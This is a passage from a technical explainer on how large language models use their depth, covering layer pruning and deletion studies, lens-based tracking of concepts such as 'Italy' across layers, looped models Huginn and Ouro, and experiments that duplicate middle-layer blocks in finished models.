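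How a benchmark collects answers also changes how much the score drops when a given layer is removed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) pruned layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in two ways. When the score came from comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, pruning the earliest layers caused most of the damage. When the model had to write its answer, pruning middle and deeper layers also caused large drops. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning over several steps needs the model's full depth. Another explanation could be that the pruned model could sometimes still identify the right answer but failed to write it in the expected format.

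Removing layers may do even more damage when a model writes longer answers. Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before each MMLU answer and again found that accuracy stayed fairly flat over a range of layer removal, although the unpruned model scored only about 43 percent this way, compared with 69 percent when it answered directly. They took this as initial evidence that writing many tokens doesn't make a task sensitive to pruning. But *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even a few layers can eliminate the benefit of giving a model more computation to answer, especially through longer chains of reasoning, while performance on knowledge tasks stayed stable. The pruned models got stuck in loops, tried fewer approaches and reflected less on their own work, and a small amount of retraining did little to fix this.

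Small errors can have this effect because they accumulate. Suppose pruning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.5 to 98 percent. The chance of getting a whole ten-step answer right then falls from 95 to 82 percent, and for a 100-step answer it falls from 61 to 13 percent. A model that checks its work could recover from some mistakes, but the pruned models did less checking. A layer can therefore seem unnecessary for short answers but still be important for long ones.

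### Whether harder problems use more layers

If models reason in steps from one layer to the next, harder problems should use more of the stack. Csordás and colleagues looked for this mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten mathematics problems and measured how much each later layer's update changed:

change(l) = |new update of layer l − original update of layer l| / |original update of layer l|

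Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a model changed the updates made by later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. Layers in the second half were still important for the output, so they seem to adjust it mostly independently of one another. Skipping these layers only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. The researchers conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mainly refines the prediction of the current token.

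They then used a depth score to summarize which layers mattered for each problem. Like the expected layer in the BERT study, it is a weighted average of layer numbers, but each layer is weighted by its effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. Individual examples also showed no sign that the model handled later steps of a calculation in later layers.

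The score may not be sensitive enough to detect a short additional step. Suppose layers 1 to 40 are equally important and the rest have no importance. The score is then 20.5. If a harder problem also uses layer 60 equally, the score rises only to 880/41, or about 21.5. With 20 problems at each level of difficulty, ordinary variation could hide that increase. The score also misses steps that happen entirely at the last token, since it counts only effects on later tokens.

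Related work on Qwen 2.5 gives some support for the main finding. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason at length, underused their layers across different kinds of training and tasks. In an exploratory comparison of eight models, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that those with a lower effective depth for their size could lose more layers before their predictions became much worse.

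*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reaches what seems to be the opposite conclusion, that easier predictions need fewer layers. The researchers used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which the model's eventual next token ranked first. In the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, this was around layer 5 for words such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For three-token facts such as "New York City" in Pythia, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

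Part of this pattern could be luck, because the tuned lens mostly predicts very common tokens in early layers. If its default prediction is "the", it will be right early whenever the next word is "the", even if the model hasn't computed anything about the sentence. But the pattern stayed much the same when the researchers counted the last time a token rose to the top ranks instead of the first, which suggests that luck doesn't fully explain it. Luck is also a weaker explanation of the result for facts, since the end of a rare name is usually not a common word.

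The researchers also tested multiple-choice questions without relying on the lens. They ran Pythia on a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative", then copied its hidden state into a run on an MMLU question. The model still output A, B, C or D when they copied the state at an early layer, but it output "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late layer. The lens results suggest that the model identifies the set of valid options in the first half of the stack and selects one in the second. The copying experiment confirms the switch between sets of answers, but it doesn't show how much reasoning the selection takes.

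These findings are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues. They concern when the final word becomes predictable, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect later computation. The word "the" could become predictable by layer 5 while the model still runs the same calculations in layers 6 to 32 as it does for a difficult noun, so the model would reach easy answers sooner without using fewer layers.

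Transformers can learn to use more depth for harder problems, even if ordinary pretraining does little to encourage this. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on a relational reasoning task. When this training did not try to preserve their general language ability, the models used more layers to combine information on harder problems and reached plausible answers earlier on easy ones. Training that preserved this ability had a smaller effect. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used deeper layers for later steps.

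### How a concept survives a missing layer

The middle layers can carry a concept without depending on any single layer because the concept is in the residual stream. If layers 12 to 19 have already written "Italy" there, layer 21 can still read it after layer 20 is deleted. Deleting a layer therefore tests how much the model depends on one more update, which may be very little. To test whether the model depends on the concept, a researcher has to remove it from the hidden states. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space content from many layers of Claude, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, even though every layer still ran.

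Deletion could also do little harm because several layers write the concept. They might hold spare copies, or each might add a small part. Suppose an answer needs "Italy" at a strength of at least 0.6. In the first case, either of two layers can supply the full strength of 1. In the second, ten layers each add 0.1:

| Layers deleted | Strength with spare copies | Strength with small additions |
|---|---|---|
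| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model gives the right answer after one deletion in either case, so distinguishing the two cases takes a continuous measure, such as next-token error. Its steady rise under pruning fits small additions better, and MMLU scores that stay flat and then collapse are what we'd expect if many small losses eventually cross a threshold. However, the models were retrained after pruning, which weakens this evidence because the error rose more abruptly without retraining.

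Comparisons between models of different sizes also suggest that layers work in small steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread similar computations over more layers. This gives some support for comparing models by relative depth, but not all the way to the output, because Sun and colleagues found that the distinct group at the end of Pythia was a single layer at every size they tested.

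When Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, MLP blocks in the feature-engineering stage produced outputs closer to those of the blocks they replaced than to their own usual outputs. In the second half of the models, blocks still produced their usual outputs, which had little in common with their neighbours'. So layers seem more interchangeable while the model is building features than when it is turning them into predictions.

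An average over all tokens can hide the remaining damage, because many tokens are easy to predict. Suppose 5 percent of the next tokens in a text depend on an inferred concept, and deleting a layer makes the model get all of these wrong. The model would still keep 95 percent of its predictions, the top of the range that Lad and colleagues report. No one has shown that deleting one layer does this, but the larger losses on mathematics suggest that averages over ordinary text understate the harm to inference.

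The evidence conflicts on whether layers in the second half of a model build on one another. In Claude Opus 4.5, intermediate results appeared in order at about 71 and 79 percent depth, and replacing them changed the answer. In Llama, Csordás and colleagues found little sign that layers this deep depend on earlier ones in this way. The models may differ, but the measurements could also explain some of the gap. The Llama experiments measured change relative to a layer's whole update, and the J-space is only a small part of Claude's hidden states. If a concept made up 1 percent of an update's squared length and was perpendicular to the rest, removing it would change the update by √0.01, or 10 percent. A necessary step could therefore look like a minor adjustment in the Llama experiments.

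## Models that run the same layers repeatedly

Researchers can delete a layer to measure how well a model works without it, or run the layer again to test whether more of the same processing helps. If the middle layers form a separate reasoning stage, a model should be able to repeat them while running the input layers before them and the output layers after them only once. For this to work, the middle layers must be able to take their own output hidden states as input, and repeating them must improve the answer.

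Looped models repeat layers throughout training, so they can learn to make repetition useful. Repeating a block of layers in a finished model is a harder test of the three-stage picture, because the model was not trained to repeat layers.

### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the three stages into a model called Huginn. It has two input layers P, a four-layer core R and two output layers C:

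e = P(text)

s(0) = random noise

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i from 1 to r

probabilities = C(s(r))

Each run of the core is a pass. With r = 32 passes, Huginn's eight layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Every pass receives e, the output of the input layers, so the core does not need to retain the text from one pass to the next. During training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of 32.

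Geiping and colleagues based this design partly on experiments that reordered the middle layers of ordinary models. They built the division into Huginn, so it shows that a model can work with such a division, but not that ordinary models develop one. Repetition didn't always help. In one failed training run, the core learned to ignore s(i−1), and the model predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one.

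Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced, repeats its whole stack. The larger version runs 48 layers four times, which makes 192 layer applications. Only the embedding and unembedding stay outside the loop, so Ouro doesn't directly test whether the middle can repeat by itself. Its training also differs from Huginn's, because the unembedding makes a prediction after every pass and all four predictions count:

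loss = [sum over passes t of p(t) × (prediction error after pass t)] − β × (entropy of p)

Here p(t) is the probability that a small "exit gate" stops the model after pass t. The entropy term keeps the gate from always stopping the model only after the last pass. Zhu and colleagues started with eight passes but reduced the number to four because training was unstable.

### How extra passes affect scores

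Huginn's scores in percent, from its developers' own tests, rise with the number of passes:

| Passes | HellaSwag (common sense) | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MMLU (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 36.1 | 23.0 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 24.9 |
| 16 | 48.7 | 34.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Guessing would give about 25 percent on each, so a single pass achieves almost nothing. On school mathematics problems, the score rises from 0 percent with one pass to 34.8 percent with 32. The low scores after one pass partly reflect Huginn's training, in which it rarely had to answer after so few passes.

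Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that always used one pass. After training on the same amount of text, it solved 1.8 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 9.0 percent for an early version of Huginn. But Huginn used far more computation per token, so this comparison doesn't show that repeating layers works better than adding new ones.

The number of useful passes also depends on the prompt. On the science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. This fits the idea that the core combines information, since more examples give it more to combine. The evidence that easier tasks need fewer passes is less consistent. Geiping and colleagues report that the HellaSwag score nearly peaks at eight passes, but the scores in the table keep rising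 well beyond eight.

For the larger Ouro, Zhu and colleagues also tested more passes than the four used for most of its training. The last two columns are for a version with further training on written reasoning:

| Passes | MMLU | OlympiadBench (olympiad science) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
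| 4 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 64.7 |
| 6 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 |

Over passes five to eight, Ouro's scores fall most on the hardest problems. Those problems should benefit most if every pass added another step of reasoning, so Ouro seems to have learned a procedure of about four passes rather than a general step that it can repeat indefinitely.

Experiments on much smaller models suggest that repeating layers helps a model combine what it knows but doesn't help it memorize more. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. But on nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, a model that ran three layers four times reached 92.2 percent accuracy, while a model with 12 separate layers reached 34.8 percent, even though both apply 12 layers in total. The gap was small with at most ten operations, at 97.9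 against 93.6 percent.

Even if extra passes improve a model's answers, the model may not be working through the problem one step per pass. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn's hidden states during arithmetic and found little evidence of this step-by-step process, though it didn't rule it out. Huginn also did much better on school mathematics when it could write out its working than when it relied on the passes alone.

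Repeating layers also takes more computation and memory. According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that memory use normally grows too, because the attention blocks store separate information about earlier tokens for each pass. Zhu and colleagues reduced Ouro's memory use by keeping only the information from the last pass while the model generated text. Its score on school mathematics barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.8 percent. Keeping only the information from the first pass lowered the score to 18.7 percent, so later tokens seem to need content that the first pass hasn't yet produced.

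### "Italy" across a pass boundary

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) looked for concepts inside Ouro, Huginn and Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary model from Nanda's replication. They counted each application of a layer as a separate layer, so Ouro had 192 layers and Huginn, run with 16 passes, had 68. A Jacobian lens aimed at Ouro's final layer showed mostly punctuation during the first three passes, but lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed meaningful words in those same passes. The lens's target can therefore change a depth profile as much as the choice of lens.

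On the prompt about the currency of the boot-shaped country, the middle layers of Ouro's first pass showed only "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appeared in the second pass and remained readable in the third and fourth. On an easier question about the city with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first by the end of the first pass. For 47 + 38, the answer did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth pass. These three prompts were hand-picked, but they suggest that harder questions take more passes.

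Wang and Reid tested whether "Italy" itself carries over from one pass to the next. They took a hidden state from the middle of the second pass and applied the average Jacobian between that point and the middle of the third. The model represents Italy at both points, but in the converted state the concept was only about a tenth as strong as in the real third-pass state, and it did no better than unrelated concepts. The same method did carry "Italy" within a single pass, and across 39 layers of Qwen.

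Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro turns its content into something close to a next-token prediction at the end of each pass, then rebuilds the concept in the next. The failed conversion is weak evidence for this, because "Italy" could cross by a route that varies with the text and disappears in the average. Interventions provide better evidence. In 192 trials, Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another, such as one country for another, and checked whether Ouro's answer changed to match:

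| Passes with the swap | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

When a swap in the second pass failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of that pass but 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. Later passes therefore seem to undo the edit. Swaps in the fourth pass have no later pass to undo them. They fail because the original answer already ranks first by then, and the edit is usually too weak to displace it.

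The rebuilding depends on information from the previous pass. Removing the direction for one concept in the prompt during the second pass changed none of 42 correct answers, while removing the ten lens directions that best described each hidden state left only 6 correct. Unlike Huginn, Ouro receives the text only once, so any clues it needs to work out "Italy" again have to carry over between passes in some form, even if the direction for "Italy" doesn't.

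### How Huginn keeps a concept

"Italy" hardly appears in Huginn, which answered "Euro" instead of "lira" when given a similar question about the country's currency before 2002. Wang and Reid tracked the word "Tokyo", using a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi. The word became readable in the second or third pass and stayed readable until the last of the 16.

Huginn's core receives the input layers' output at every pass, so it could either store "Tokyo" and pass it along or work out the answer again each time. To find out, Wang and Reid cut off that input partway through. The answer's typical rank was 11 just before the cut, fell to 2,749 within one pass, and then dropped to around 40,000, which is about what chance would give. In another test, they switched to the input from a different prompt partway through. The final answer matched the new prompt in all 30 trials,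 including those with the switch at pass 12.

Huginn therefore keeps a concept only by recomputing it, and its hidden states retain information for about two passes. This makes it more like Ouro than the contrast between "carrying" and "rebuilding" suggests. The main difference is that Ouro converts its content into something close to a prediction between passes, while Huginn continues from an unconverted hidden state and still has access to the original input.

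### Four bands and a plateau

Wang and Reid also counted how often tracked words appeared among the lens directions that best described the hidden states. They give full layer-by-layer results for one prompt, which asks what the largest land animal eats. In every pass through Ouro, layers 24 to 40 had more of these words per layer than the other layers did, so the model has four bands instead of one. The difference is moderate: in the fourth pass, for example, the count was 22.3 per layer inside the band and 16.6 outside it.

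Huginn's profile is mostly flat. The count was 5 in the first group of layers, between 31 and 44 in each of eleven consecutive groups in the core, and 92 in the group that contains the output layers. This looks like a steady middle stage followed by a distinct output stage, as intended.

The division at the start is less clear, because the count keeps rising through the first few passes of the core. "Tokyo" becomes readable after two or three passes (10 to 14 layer applications, or 15 to 21 percent of the way through). The core therefore seems to do some of the early work that the three-stage picture assigns to the input layers. The flat part appeared only after Wang and Reid added a lens for the end of every pass. When they used only four lenses for the whole model, the counts seemed to rise steadily with depth, because some layers were farther from a lens's target than others.

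Repeating layers also lets researchers compare the same weights at several depths, which ordinary models don't allow. Wang and Reid compared the average effects of Ouro's layers on the final output. Two applications of the same layer were no more alike than other pairs, with an average similarity of 0.68 compared with 0.71 for all pairs. When they instead measured each application's effect at the end of its own pass, the same layer's effects had an average similarity of 0.89 between passes. A layer can therefore have much the same effect within each pass, while its effect on the final output depends on which pass it runs in.

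Wang and Reid conclude that both looped models have a workspace like the one in ordinary models, but some of their results fit this conclusion poorly. In their version of the test with ambiguous inputs, Qwen's hidden state switched from one reading to the other over a narrow range of mixtures, 0.10 wide. The range was 0.55 wide in Ouro and 0.76 in Huginn, close to the 0.8 expected if the hidden state only copied the mixture. It was 0.20 wide in a version of Ouro with further training on reasoning, so looping itself may not cause the more gradual change.

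### Reporting computed and injected concepts

Wang and Reid replaced a concept that each model had already computed and was about to output. The replacement appeared among the model's top five predictions in 98 percent of trials for Huginn (124 of 126), 80 percent for Ouro and 69 percent for Qwen.

They then injected concepts unrelated to the model's task into the tokens of the user's instruction, and checked how highly the model ranked those concepts among its predictions for the reply. None of the 97 injected concepts reached Huginn's top 100 predictions at any injection strength, though the strongest injections improved the typical rank from about 40,700 to 16,300. Qwen also failed, with a best result of rank 173, but Ouro ranked the injected concept first in 31 percent of trials.

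Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training. Every pass has to end in a state that the unembedding can read, so the model may learn a general way to turn the contents of its middle layers into words. An injected concept could then be put into words the same way. Huginn's training scored only the prediction after the output layers. Because the number of passes was random, the core had some pressure to stay readable at every depth. That might be enough to change a word the model was already about to output, but not to express an unrelated concept.

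The results also have a simpler possible explanation. A swap near the end of Huginn's run has little distance to travel, while an injected concept has to move from the instruction to the reply. Each pass brings back the original text, which doesn't contain the injected concept, so the concept could fade within a couple of passes, before reaching the reply. This would produce the same failure whether or not training had made each pass readable.

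Training every pass to be readable can't always be necessary for a model to name injected concepts, because Claude named them in most trials in the study by Gurnee and colleagues, and Wang and Reid describe Claude as a standard transformer. Wang and Reid tested only one main model of each design, and those models also differ in size, data and access to the input. A fairer test would be to train two small looped models that differ only in whether the intermediate passes have to make predictions.

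### Repeating a block in a finished model

In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, David Noel Ng (2026) describes taking first place on a public leaderboard for open models in 2024 with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model in which he duplicated a block of seven middle layers without changing any weights. Writing as dnhkng in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, he reports that repeating one layer or a very short block had no effect, repeating too many layers made the model worse, and only blocks of about seven layers helped. He suggests that training creates circuits that work only when the whole block stays together.

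Ng claims that the scores improved on all the leaderboard's benchmarks. A copy of the model's description page, *RYS XLarge*, lists gains on five of the six:

| Benchmark | Change relative to the original score |
|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | +17.7% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +8.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +2.6% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | +2.5% |
| MMLU-PRO (many subjects) | +0.3% |
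| IFEval (following instructions) | −2.1% |

The gain on MuSR is less than four percentage points, from about 20 to 24. Still, the largest gains are on reasoning and mathematics, as we'd expect if the repeated block helps with inference.

A repeated block could also improve an answer without any further reasoning. Suppose that before the block, a wrong answer leads by 0.8 points, and the block adds 2 points to the right answer and 1.5 to the wrong one. After one run, the wrong answer still leads by 2.3 to 2. If the second run simply adds the same amounts again, the right answer leads by 4 to 3.8. More repetitions should then help further, but in the comments on *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, a follow-up post, Ng reports that including the same block several times brought no additional benefit, which he found surprising. Further repetition may push the hidden states too far from those the later layers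 were trained on.

Independent tests support the basic effect but not Ng's account of which blocks work. In *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, a user reports large gains from repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B. With 50 questions per test, correct answers in logical deduction rose from 11 to 38, which is too large a change to be sampling error. The gain in school mathematics, from 24 to 32, could plausibly be luck. The starting score for logical deduction is close to guessing if there are five options, so repeating the layers might partly have fixed how the model gave its answers.

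Testing many blocks makes lucky results more likely. *One Layer, +12%*, from Austin's Nerdy Things, covers 667 configurations of small models and reports a gain from repeating a single layer, a change Ng had found useless. Suppose repetition never changed a model's true accuracy of 50 percent, and each configuration answered a different random set of 100 questions. The best of the 667 would still score about 15 points above the average by chance. Using the same questions for every configuration reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so the fairest test of a chosen block uses questions that weren't used to choose it.

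The benefit may not be specific to the middle layers either. *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) repeated only the attention blocks and found that repeating those in the initial layers once or twice often improved performance considerably. On the three-stage reading, repeating these layers should help least, because they would receive input they had already processed. Repeating equally long blocks of layers at every depth, in several models and on new questions, would show whether repeating the middle layers helps most.
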